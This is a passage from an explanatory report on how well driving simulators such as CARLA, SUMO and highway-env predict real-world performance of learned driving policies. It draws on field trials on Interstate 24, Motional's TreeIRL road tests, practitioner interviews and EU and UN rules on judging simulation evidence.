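| Policy | Original version in CARLA | Van-ready version in CARLA | Collisions in 30 episodes, van-ready version | Successes on the van |
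|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-SAC | 63% | 20% | 12 | Not tested |
| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 27% | 9 | 49 of 60 |
| VLM-RL | 40% | 20% | 8 | 21 of 60 |

In the two harder van scenarios, DriveVLM-RL's lead over VLM-RL is much too large to be chance. In CARLA, the van-ready versions of the two policies succeeded in 8 and 6 of 30 episodes each. If they were equally good, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about three-quarters of the time. DriveVLM-RL also had one more collision than VLM-RL.

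The researchers give more weight to collision speed. The version of DriveVLM-RL prepared for the van averaged 1.5 km/h at collision, compared with 5.8 km/h for VLM-RL. But the figures vary widely between runs, and the paper's statement that DriveVLM-RL had the lowest collision speed "at every stage" is wrong, because with the new controls and the exact map it averaged 1.18 km/h and VLM-RL averaged 0.14 km/h.

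The original versions give slightly better support, because DriveVLM-RL led VLM-RL more clearly in them. But ChatScene-SAC was the best of the three by that measure, and the researchers left it out of the van trial because its hand-written reward did not use a vision-language model. A poor result there would have contradicted the original ranking, and a good one would have contradicted their explanation. With only two policies on the van, a simulator that ranked them at random would be right half the time.

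The comparison also gives limited evidence about the two rewards because the van-ready version of each method came from a single training run. Another run with the same reward might have produced a better or worse policy, as happened with Tetteh and Fleming's in MetaDrive.

### Finding the source of a mismatch

When a car fails in reality after succeeding in a simulator, the fault may lie in the simulated sensors, the simulated vehicle or both. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, separated these causes with a small model car on indoor tracks. They ran the same tasks in four ways:

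| Test mode | Vehicle | Sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real | Simulated |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real, with simulated obstacles added |
| Real-world test | Real | Real |

They tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that steered from camera images and had learned by imitating real drives in the first room. The other used lidar to find obstacles and conventional software to plan a path around them. Both systems completed an easy course in every mode. Differences appeared on a harder course and in a second, unfamiliar room. The table shows how many runs ended with the car hitting an obstacle or leaving the track.

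| System and course | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real-world test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, harder course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, harder course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

In simulation, the camera system failed on a course that the real car completed every time, and it succeeded in a room where the real car always failed. None of the lidar system's real-world failures on the harder course occurred in simulation.

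Using a real vehicle with simulated sensors did little to fix this, although the simulated vehicle had clear faults. In left turns, for example, its turning radius was 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres. Real sensor data made a larger difference. Lambertenghi and colleagues confirmed this for the lidar system by giving its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The car then completed all eight runs, both in the simulator and on the real track.

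The lidar result shows how a simulator that supplies true obstacle positions, as highway-env does by default, can hide failures that appear once a car has to detect them itself.

The experiment is less informative about the direction of the errors that simulator-trained policies would make, because its camera system had learned from real images and was unfamiliar with simulated ones, whereas a policy trained in CARLA is unfamiliar with real ones. There were also few runs, and a model car in a room avoids much of the physics of a full-size vehicle. Mixed reality matched the real failures best, but it still needs a real vehicle and a track, so it can check only a few of the cases that a simulator can run.

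### Measuring how well a simulator predicts

The question that Huang and colleagues raised with two policies has a standard test, which needs more of them. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed running many policies in both a simulator and the real world, then calculating the correlation between the two sets of scores. If policy *i* scores *x<sub>i</sub>* in the simulator and *y<sub>i</sub>* in reality, the sim-to-real correlation coefficient is

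$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}}$$

where *x̄* and *ȳ* are the average scores. As the survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) explains, a value near 1 means that simulated performance predicts real performance well, and a value near 0 means that it offers little guidance.

Kadian and colleagues studied a small indoor robot that uses a camera to reach a given point. They scanned a laboratory room to make a matching simulation and tested nine navigation models in both. With the simulator settings from a 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. On a second score, which also rewards short paths, the correlation was 0.603, and 9 of the 36 pairs of models changed order between simulation and reality.

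Much of the mismatch arose because the simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, and the models had learned to use this to cut corners. The real robot stopped when it touched a wall. After the researchers changed a few settings, the correlation for success rose to 0.844 and the number of reversed pairs fell to 5. A small change to the collision rules can therefore determine whether a simulator ranks policies usefully, which is a reason to examine SUMO's collision defaults carefully.

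The improved figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose settings that gave a high correlation for these nine models. It is also imprecise because there are so few models, and a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.4 to 0.97. *Out of the Box* (2021) adds that the room was very simple, with large boxes as obstacles, an even floor and no doorways.

Even a perfect correlation between simulated and real crash rates would support only a ranking of the policies. If five policies crash in 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of simulated episodes, and in 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of real ones, the correlation is 1, but the real crash rates are ten times as high as the simulated ones.

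None of the vehicle trials described above reported this coefficient or tested a policy trained under a cost limit. The closest study is by Osiński and colleagues, who tested ten kinds of policy and found a poor correlation, but they measured safety-driver takeovers rather than crashes.

Good driving policies should hardly ever crash, which makes them harder to study by correlation than the indoor robot. If ten policies each crashed on average once every 10,000 kilometres and each drove 100 kilometres on a test track, there would most likely be no crashes. Every policy would then have the same real-world score, and the correlation would be undefined. Researchers would have to compare more frequent events, such as safety-driver interventions or hard braking, and show separately that these predict crashes.

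## Results from public roads

Track trials use staged encounters, but on a public road most other drivers don't know that an experiment is under way. Researchers near Nashville have tested simulator-trained policies in ordinary traffic, in cars and speed-limit signs. In Las Vegas, a company tested a planner that had learned from human driving. None of these teams used highway-env, CARLA or SUMO to train the system it tested on the road.

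### A hundred cars in the rush hour

Dense motorway traffic can form stop-and-go waves even without an accident. One driver brakes, the next brakes a little harder, and the disturbance travels backwards. A car that slows early and leaves a larger gap can absorb part of the wave, which saves fuel for the cars behind it.

The CIRCLES Consortium, a group of four US universities, tested this idea on Interstate 24 from 14 to 18 November 2022, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a fleet of 100 cars, 97 of them Nissan Rogues, with more than 150 hired drivers. The drivers steered while the software controlled only speed and following distance.

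*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model of a Californian motorway in the traffic simulator SUMO predicted a 25% fuel saving with 10% of the cars automated. Members of the team had earlier built Flow, which connects SUMO to reinforcement learning. For Interstate 24, the team wrote a single-lane simulator instead of using SUMO, because a large traffic model needs careful calibration and runs slowly.

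The lead car in that lane replays speeds that an instrumented car recorded on Interstate 24. The controlled car follows it, with 24 IDM cars behind. The researchers chose IDM settings that make traffic waves grow at low speeds, as they do among human drivers. Replaying a log is less of a problem here than at a junction, because drivers rarely react to the car behind them. But no car could cut in during training, although a large gap makes cutting in more likely.

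### The controller and its limits

Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain a version that sets the car's acceleration directly. They trained it on four recordings with strong waves, using a random 50-second piece for each episode. The policy receives its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. It also receives suggested speeds for its present position and for points up to a kilometre ahead, which a central server works out from live traffic data about three minutes old. Its reward at each step is

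$$r = -0.06\,\bar E - 0.02\,a^2 - 0.6\,\mathbb{1}[h \text{ outside its limits}] - 0.005\,\frac{h}{v}$$

Here *Ē* is the average fuel use of the controlled car and the 24 behind it, *a* is the controlled car's acceleration, *h* is its gap to the car ahead and *v* is its speed. The last term discourages long gaps and applies only when the gap is above 10 metres and the speed is above 1 metre per second. The reward has no term for collisions because fixed rules deal with them.

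The rules keep the speed between 0 and 35 metres per second and the acceleration between −3 and 1.5 m/s². If the gap exceeds both 120 metres and six seconds of travel, the car must accelerate. It must brake at 3 m/s² whenever

$$h \le 6\left[\left(1+\tfrac{4}{30}\right)v + 1 - v_{\text{lead}}\right]$$

where *v*<sub>lead</sub> is the speed of the car ahead. The formula deliberately exaggerates the controlled car's speed and then requires at least six seconds before a collision. With both cars at 30 metres per second, the smallest permitted gap is 30 metres.

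This rule would not prevent a collision in an emergency stop. If the car ahead braked at 6 m/s² from that speed, it would stop in 75 metres. The controlled car, braking at 3 m/s², would need 150 metres and have only 105. Lichtlé and colleagues say they add a further safety layer on the road, and a human driver could brake harder.

Most of the fleet used a different version. The Nissans did not accept outside acceleration commands, so the team built a circuit that imitated cruise-control button presses. The software chose the cruise-control settings, and Nissan's adaptive cruise control kept the distance to the car ahead. If the week passed without a collision, that system and the drivers would be much of the reason.

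### Predicted savings and what the cameras recorded

Lichtlé and colleagues tested the acceleration version on six recordings kept out of training, with 4% of the simulated cars under its control. Miles per gallon rose by 4% to 20%, depending on how many waves the recording contained. When the simulation included a model of lane changes, the range was 6% to 15%. The researchers describe the best result with lane changes, a 15.4% rise in miles per gallon, as a cut of more than 15% in energy use, but it is equivalent to a 13% cut in fuel use.

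Jang and colleagues give separate predictions for the cruise-control version chosen for the trial, again with 4% of cars controlled. The ranges below cover two ways of calculating the suggested speeds.

| Simulated traffic | Human drivers only | With the controller | Fuel saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-go waves | 37.9 mpg | 46.0–49.2 mpg | 17–23% |
| Bottleneck | 33.6 mpg | 34.6 mpg | 3% |
| Free-flowing | 36.9 mpg | 36.8 mpg | None |

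This controller combines two policies, one for low speeds and one for high speeds. The low-speed policy saved the most fuel in traffic waves, but it would have slowed everyone by more than a quarter if used alone in free-flowing traffic. The team compared 12 candidate vehicle controllers on fuel economy, traffic flow and average speed, none of which is a measure of safety.

A set of 276 cameras tracked every vehicle along four miles of the motorway. The researchers calculated fuel use, rather than measuring it, from each vehicle's speed and acceleration and the road's gradient. They used fitted formulas of the kind that *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) describes.

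Lee and colleagues report results for two of the five days. On 16 November the controllers were on only 38% of the time. This rose to 78% the next day because the drivers had become more comfortable with the system and traffic information reached the cars more reliably. In one wave on the 16th, two cars with active controllers visibly damped the disturbance. It grew again as four inactive cars passed through it, and then several active cars damped it once more. A patch of high fuel use that morning also coincided with a group of inactive cars.

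The theory would predict these observations, but Lee and colleagues call the wave an anecdote. They say only that the cars "may still have had some positive contribution" to fuel efficiency, and they report no overall saving to compare with the predicted 17–23%. Measuring one would require comparable traffic without the controllers, which is hard to find because rush hours differ from day to day. An earlier test with four cars does not provide a measured saving either, because the 11% that Jang and colleagues quote for it also came from simulation.

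Reinforcement learning was also only one of the methods tested. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* refers to "various control algorithms", and *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) mentions controllers based on mathematical models as well as AI.

The trial is weak evidence about collision avoidance. A hundred cars driving two hours a day for five days at 80 km/h would cover about 80,000 kilometres, which is too little to distinguish a good crash rate from a bad one, even if the controllers had been on the whole time.

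### Speed limits that learned in a simulator

On 8 March 2024 a learned policy began controlling the electronic speed-limit signs on 17 miles of the same motorway. The signs hang from 67 gantries about half a mile apart, and the policy updates them every 30 seconds. In its first six months it made 34 million decisions, affecting 28 million trips. By those counts the deployment is far larger than the car trial, though the policy only advises drivers to slow down and never controls a vehicle.

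Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment*, trained the policy in TransModeler, a commercial traffic simulator. The training road had seven miles of motorway, eight speed limit signs and one busy slip road that caused a jam. They assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs. Every sign uses the same network, which receives the speed and density of traffic at two nearby sensors and the limit on the next sign down the road, then chooses a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The reward is higher for limits that match the traffic, step down smoothly before a jam and stay high when the road is clear.

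US rules allow the limit to fall by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next as drivers approach slow traffic. The signs therefore choose in order, starting with the one furthest down the road, and each can pick only from the limits that satisfy the rule. If the next sign shows 40, the program removes 60 and 70 from the list before the policy chooses. Three further checks can change the result:

| Check | What it does |
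|---|---|
| Speed matching | Moves some limits of 30 or 70 closer to the speed of the traffic |
| Legal maximum | Lowers any limit above the maximum for that stretch |
| No isolated peaks | Changes a sequence such as 30, 60, 50 to 30, 50, 50 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the policy ran without intervention up to 98% of the time. That figure excludes signs with a special legal maximum, which the policy had not encountered in training. Including them lowers the share to 81% in one direction and 87% in the other. The 98% also includes decisions made after the program had removed some of the policy's options. For much of the day the road is clear and the right speed limit is 70. The choice is harder in the rush hour, when the policy ran without intervention in 93% of westbound decisions and 87% of eastbound ones, again excluding the special signs.

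The researchers compared the policy with the hand-written rules that previously controlled the signs. For 15 weekday mornings they gave both programs the same sensor data, although only the policy controlled the signs. They calculated what drivers would have seen under each program. When traffic between two signs fell below 30 mph, the policy had shown 30 on the sign before that stretch 88.6% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the old rules. Both programs rarely gave false warnings, and at about the same rate. The policy also reacted to unexpected jams in less than a minute on average, compared with just over two minutes for the old rules.

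*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides good evidence that a policy from a simulator can be useful on a real road, in traffic it never trained on. In simulation, the policy kept traffic moving better than the old rules and with less variation in speed. The comparison on the road measured warnings and delays instead, so it doesn't confirm the predictions from simulation.

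### The 26% reduction in crashes

The 2025 paper's abstract also credits the signs with 26% fewer crashes and 50% fewer secondary crashes, which result from an earlier crash. These figures compare the year before the signs began operating in June 2023 with the year after.

| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| While signs showed a reduced limit, or would have | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
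| At other times | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Both together | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The 26% seems to come from adding the 14% fall to the 12% rise. Presumably the assumption is that, without the signs, crashes would have risen as much when the signs could help as they did when the signs could not. That is possible, but the total number of crashes, which the paper does not give, hardly changed. Traffic grew by 6.6%, so crashes per vehicle fell by 5% to 6%.

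Very little of this can be credited to reinforcement learning. The learned policy was introduced more than eight months into the second year, so hand-written rules controlled the signs for most of that year. Zhang and colleagues say they combined the two periods to get a larger sample and to avoid seasonal effects, and they call the crash results preliminary.

### TreeIRL in Las Vegas

Motional, a self-driving car company, tested a planner called TreeIRL on public roads with a safety driver on board (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025). A tree search tries out sequences of braking and accelerating up to eight seconds ahead and proposes 100 candidate paths, and a neural network picks the one that looks most human. The planner controls speed along a lane but does not change lanes.

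The network learned by *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward that a person wrote. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour, here 1,360 hours of expert driving, and looks for a reward that would explain it. TreeIRL's network gives each candidate path *i* a score *z<sub>i</sub>*, which becomes a probability:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

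Training raises the probability of the candidate closest to what the human driver did, so the network can learn without crashing, even in simulation. But imitation teaches it little about emergencies, which are rare in recordings of good drivers. Collision avoidance relies mainly on the tree search, which uses penalties that the engineers wrote by hand.

The engineers also trained a small policy by trial and error to guide the search. It made the car overcautious, probably because it had information only about the vehicle directly ahead and could not anticipate a cut-in. The car needed a plan at least every 100 milliseconds, but a search took 912 milliseconds with this policy guiding every stage. With IDM filling in the rest of each path, the search took 10 milliseconds. The version that drove in Las Vegas therefore used IDM, the same formula as highway-env's background cars, and contained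 no policy learned by trial and error.

### Did the planners rank alike?

Motional compared TreeIRL with three other planners: the tree search alone, an older planner called DriveIRL that scores a standard set of paths, and DriveIRL-Safe, which first discards paths likely to cause a collision. It tested all four in nuPlan, in a more detailed commercial simulator that runs the car's full software, and on public roads. Both simulators used log replay, in runs of 20 or 30 seconds. The takeover counts below are calculated from the published miles per takeover.

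| Planner | nuPlan, at-fault collisions | nuPlan, difficult cut-ins only | Full-software simulator, front collisions | Road miles | Safety takeovers | Miles per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeIRL | 1% | 19% | 3% | 268 | 15 | 17.9 |
| Tree search alone | 1% | 31% | 4% | 116 | 15 | 7.7 |
| DriveIRL-Safe | 1% | 16% | 3% | 88 | 13 | 6.8 |
| DriveIRL | 1% | 34% | 5% | 64 | 45 | 1.4 |

The main nuPlan test, with 7,051 scenarios, did not distinguish between the four planners. In the harder simulated tests, DriveIRL performed worst, as it did on the road. DriveIRL-Safe matched or slightly outperformed TreeIRL in those tests, but on the road it needed more than twice as many takeovers per mile as TreeIRL.

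Simulation poorly predicted the size of the differences. DriveIRL had less than twice TreeIRL's rate of front collisions in the full-software simulator, but about 12 times its rate of takeovers on the road. The order for comfort reversed, with DriveIRL braking sharply least often in that simulator and most often in Las Vegas.

The difference between takeovers and collisions explains part of the mismatch. A safety driver takes over when the car seems dangerous, but when Motional re-simulated the takeovers, many would not have ended in a crash. Takeovers also involve sudden braking, which counts against a planner's comfort. Tomov and colleagues still call the contrast striking and warn against relying on simulation alone.

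The TreeIRL paper describes its planner as nearly a hundred times safer than DriveIRL on the road. That claim holds only for failures in following the car ahead, which led to a takeover every 2.6 miles with DriveIRL and to none with TreeIRL. TreeIRL still needed a takeover every 18 miles for other reasons, so it was far from ready to drive without a safety driver.

Motional also tried GigaFlow's self-play method, which had transferred well between simulators. Motional's version left the drivable area in 11% of nuPlan scenarios, compared with 1% for TreeIRL, and the company never tested it on public roads. Motional had to rebuild the system because neither the code nor the trained network was available, so the poor result may be due more to its reimplementation than to the method.

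### Crediting a fleet's record

Fleets that run without safety drivers can cover enough distance to measure a crash rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, reported in 2026 that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do. The institute's view carries extra weight because it doesn't operate the cars, whereas the teams that built the three systems described above also evaluated them.

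A good fleet record is evidence about the whole service, because the crash rate depends on the sensors, the maps, the planner, any hand-written safety checks and the company's choice of streets and weather. The fleet's software also changes, so a total covering several years combines results from many versions.

In Motional's tests, sharp braking depended heavily on a minor component, the program that smooths a planned path before it reaches the steering and brakes. The engineers tried two such programs with the same planners. With the more elaborate one, DriveIRL braked sharply about half as often per mile as with the simpler one, but the tree search did so more than twice as often. Someone comparing only the finished cars could easily have attributed the difference to the planners' training.

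To credit an improvement to a training method, researchers have to change only that method. The nearest example here is the comparison of TreeIRL with the tree search alone, because both used the same car and smoothing program. Adding the learned scorer more than doubled the distance between takeovers. With 15 takeovers for each system, chance would seldom produce a gap that large. This result is evidence for learning from human drivers rather than for learning by trial and error.

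It is even harder to judge how much credit a public testbed such as nuPlan deserves. Motional used it to tune its search and to reject weak planners before the more expensive tests. This saved time and probably reduced risk on the road, but a simulator used this way can help a company build a safer car even if it cannot predict how often the car will crash.

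## How developers and regulators judge simulation evidence

Motional used simulators to reject weak planners and tested the rest on public roads. Practitioners at other companies describe a similar process. In the EU, a manufacturer must show that its simulator is credible before it can use simulated results to support the approval of a driverless vehicle.

### Nine interviews about testing

For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving systems, each at a different company, in six countries. Seven were contacts of the researchers, who recruited the other two by approaching companies. They also tried social media but recruited nobody that way.

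Eight of the nine described testing in stages, with real parts replacing simulated ones. Engineers start with a model of the system, then run the actual software, then add the vehicle's computers and other hardware, and finally test the whole vehicle. Simulation covers large numbers of scenarios and those too dangerous to try with a real vehicle. Test tracks add real sensors, and public roads add situations that the simulation may not represent well. Teams often return to an earlier stage when the software changes.

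Whether a simulator is good enough depends on what is being tested. One that suits planning tests may be useless for testing perception, and software alone cannot reveal hardware faults or delays. One interviewee said that engineers could often test older, rule-based systems with simple lists of objects, the kind of input highway-env provides, but that learned systems increasingly need full sensor data. Another had seen neural networks behave differently after engineers converted and compressed them to fit a vehicle's computer, a step that policies used only in a simulator do not go through.

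The interviewees had no single threshold for deciding when they had tested enough. They combined requirements set in advance, success rates, scenario coverage, mileage targets and comparisons with human drivers. When the numbers were inconclusive, some relied on experience, and two said that time and resources also limited testing. One used a *safety case*, a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence, but still found it hard to say what counts as "safe enough".

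Song and colleagues list 13 problems that limit confidence in test results. The interviewees had partial remedies for some, such as adding recorded road data to their scenario collections. They knew of no established way to tell when scenarios are comprehensive or realistic enough, and no general solution for failures that engineers cannot reproduce. One interviewee complained that companies rarely publish comparable results. Academic testbeds have public results, but these seldom involve a real vehicle.

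Nine interviews can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is. By the calculation used earlier for collision-free episodes, a practice that none of nine randomly sampled companies used could still be in use at up to 28% of companies. This sample was not random, and none of the interviewees was based in the United States. The researchers relied on what interviewees told them and did not inspect test records. Later interviews raised few new themes, but the researchers warn against treating the findings as representative of the industry.

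### What one car maker thought of academic methods

For *From Research to Practice* (2026), Song, Nouri and colleagues worked with 21 practitioners at one car maker. Four of them proposed 12 open questions about testing, and a group of five rated each question from 1 to 5.

Two questions about *end-to-end* systems, in which one learned model does everything from perception to driving decisions, tied for first place with an average rating of 4.40. One was how this design should change the way engineers test, and the other was how to argue that the testing is complete. The question of how to validate a simulator and manage its differences from reality averaged 4.20. With five raters, a one-point difference in one person's rating would account for that gap, so the practitioners considered the simulator question almost as pressing.

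The researchers searched for work on the top two questions and kept 17 of 1,389 papers. Sixteen propose ways to generate dangerous scenarios, and only one addresses completeness.

The practitioners found most of the methods relevant, and the company already used techniques similar to one of them, which estimates the probability of rare failures. They especially liked a method that calculates the hardest situations a car can still physically handle, because differences in performance are clearest near that limit. They also valued a method that puts misleading patterns on a simulated pedestrian's clothes, because they had seen clothing colours cause real perception failures.

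They were more doubtful about two methods that use reinforcement learning to make a car break requirements such as speed limits, because the resulting scenarios might be unrealistic. They had similar doubts about altering individual pixels in ways a real camera might never record. Some methods were too complicated to fit into the company's tools, and engineers could not freely modify many of the company's own scenarios because they were recordings.

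These are first impressions from a workshop where the practitioners heard summaries of the papers but did not try the methods. The papers are about testing driving systems, so the review does not show what the practitioners would think of using safe reinforcement learning to train one.

### The rules in late 2026

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. It treats a risk as unreasonable if the risk is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. Simulation can support an application, but the regulation also lists physical tests. In one, the car follows a vehicle that brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² or more. In another, it enters a motorway while vehicles approach from behind at different speeds. After approval, the manufacturer must report every year on the vehicle's safety in use and show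 that it is consistent with the earlier assessment.

The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), added requirements for automated valet parking but left the rules on simulation unchanged. Other driverless vehicles still come under a scheme that allows at most 1,500 registrations of each type per year.

The UN rules are newer. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026), but they were not yet in force in early December. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July, giving them six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object.

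A companion text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a separate agreement that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country decides how much of such a text to adopt into national law, and gives written reasons if it cannot adopt the text.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems: Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, reproduces an official's explanation of the approach. Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case, and monitoring after launch than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

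The UN's guidance on simulation comes from general guidelines for automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024) describes a proposal to turn them into provisions on the credibility of virtual testing. A proposed amendment to the global text from June 2026 would add a duty to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) reports that further guidance on interpreting the rules may go to a vote in March 2027.

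According to GlobalAutoRegs, assessors may also ask a manufacturer to vary its scenarios, for example by changing the starting conditions, to check that its evidence is representative. This makes it harder to pass by choosing favourable scenarios. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that participants at a workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones in other UN rules had not yet agreed on how to handle uncertainty and safety margins.

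### A credibility assessment in five steps

The EU regulation has the most detailed of these requirements. A manufacturer that wants simulated results to count must document its simulator in a "simulation handbook", which the approval authority can check by running its own physical tests. The main requirements can be grouped into five steps.

The manufacturer states what the simulator is meant to test and in which conditions. For example, a simulator might be credible only for motorway driving in dry weather at 60 to 100 km/h. The scrutiny it needs depends on how strongly its results influence the driving system and how badly an error could hurt people.

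**The manufacturer documents the model and its limits.** It justifies each simplifying assumption, explains how that assumption limits the simulator, and checks the code for errors. It also estimates numerical errors, such as the one that SUMO's one-second steps caused in the earlier cut-in example. A sensitivity analysis then shows which settings affect the results most.

Engineers run matching scenarios in the simulator and in physical tests, and compare measures such as speed, position, time to collision and when braking begins. The regulation does not specify how closely the results must agree, so the manufacturer chooses a tolerance and justifies it. This lets the same rules cover very different tools, but the authority has to notice if the tolerance is too generous.

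**Quantify the error.** The manufacturer estimates the uncertainty in the simulator's inputs, settings and structure, works out how it affects the results and adds a safety margin where necessary. Suppose engineers stage 20 cut-ins on a track and simulate the same 20. The smallest gap between the cars is on average 0.6 metres longer in the simulator than on the track, and the standard deviation of this error is 0.4 metres. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a margin that covers 95% of them is

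$$m = \bar e + 1.645\,s_e = 0.6 + 1.645 \times 0.4 \approx 1.26 \text{ m}$$

where *ē* is the average error and *s<sub>e</sub>* its standard deviation. A simulated run in which the cars come within a metre of each other should therefore not count as a pass, even though they never touch. With only 20 tests, the margin should be somewhat wider, because *ē* and *s<sub>e</sub>* are themselves estimates. The regulation leaves the choice of formula to the manufacturer.

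The manufacturer keeps every version of the simulator that produced data for the application and can trace each result to the version and settings used. If the simulator uses random numbers, the manufacturer must be able to repeat a run exactly.

### The same steps for a highway-env paper

Suppose a paper reports that a policy trained in highway-v0 with the default settings had no collisions in 100 episodes. The table shows how far this result could go toward meeting developers' and regulators' standards for simulation evidence.

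| Step | Could the paper meet it? | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Define the intended use | Yes | State that the result covers 40-second runs on a simulated motorway, with exact positions and default traffic |
| Document the model and its limits | Mostly | Describe the public code and its assumptions, and test how much each one matters |
| Compare with physical tests | No | A vehicle, a track and matching scenarios |
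| Quantify the error | Only in part | Report sampling error and differences between training runs; the error relative to a real road stays unknown |
| Control versions | Yes | Publish the code, version, settings and random seeds |

An honest statement of intended use would already rule out many uses. For example, a policy that cannot slow below 20 metres per second could not stop behind the braking vehicle in the EU's test.

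In the second step, the researchers could document the assumption that following cars brake without a reaction delay, but they could not justify it for a claim about cut-ins, because the delay can determine whether the cars collide. They could add delays of different lengths and report how the collision rate changes. This requires some programming and computer time but no real car.

Recorded traffic could partly replace the physical comparison. If the researchers used it to show that the simulated cars keep gaps and brake much as cars on a real motorway do, they would have validated one part of the simulator. They would still have no real vehicle to compare with the ego vehicle's motion and sensing.

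The regulation suggests estimating the error by comparing different modelling approaches. The researchers could run the frozen policy among several kinds of simulated driver, as BehaviorBench did. Widely varying results would show that the original figure depends heavily on the traffic model, but even similar results could be wrong if all the models share the same fault.

Researchers who use CARLA can more easily compare their simulator with a real car, because CARLA simulates cameras and vehicle physics that they can measure on one. Osiński and colleagues made this comparison for steering. It calibrates one part of the simulator but does not show that simulated crashes or near misses match real ones.

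Version control is harder in CARLA because results have differed between releases and between repeats of the same test. To meet the EU's requirement, a team would first have to show that it can repeat its runs exactly.

### A research paper is not an application for approval

Researchers can fairly reply that the regulation is for manufacturers who want to sell vehicles. A paper that uses a testbed only to rank methods does not need a simulation handbook. Requiring track tests would also shut out groups that cannot afford a car. The regulation exempts some tools from the credibility assessment, depending on how critical their results are to safety.

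Even so, defining the intended use, documenting the model and recording the version are worthwhile for any paper. These steps take little effort and overlap with the earlier reporting list for simulator settings.

The full standard applies when somebody uses a simulated result to support a claim or a decision about real vehicles. Examples are an abstract that calls a policy safe for driving without limiting the claim to the simulator, and a team that cites a simulated collision rate as a reason to let a policy control a car among other road users. The standard also applies when a manufacturer relies on somebody else's simulator in an application for approval, because the EU regulation requires the manufacturer to explain why it trusts outside tools and data. If the simulator were highway-env, the manufacturer would have to do the physical comparison itself.
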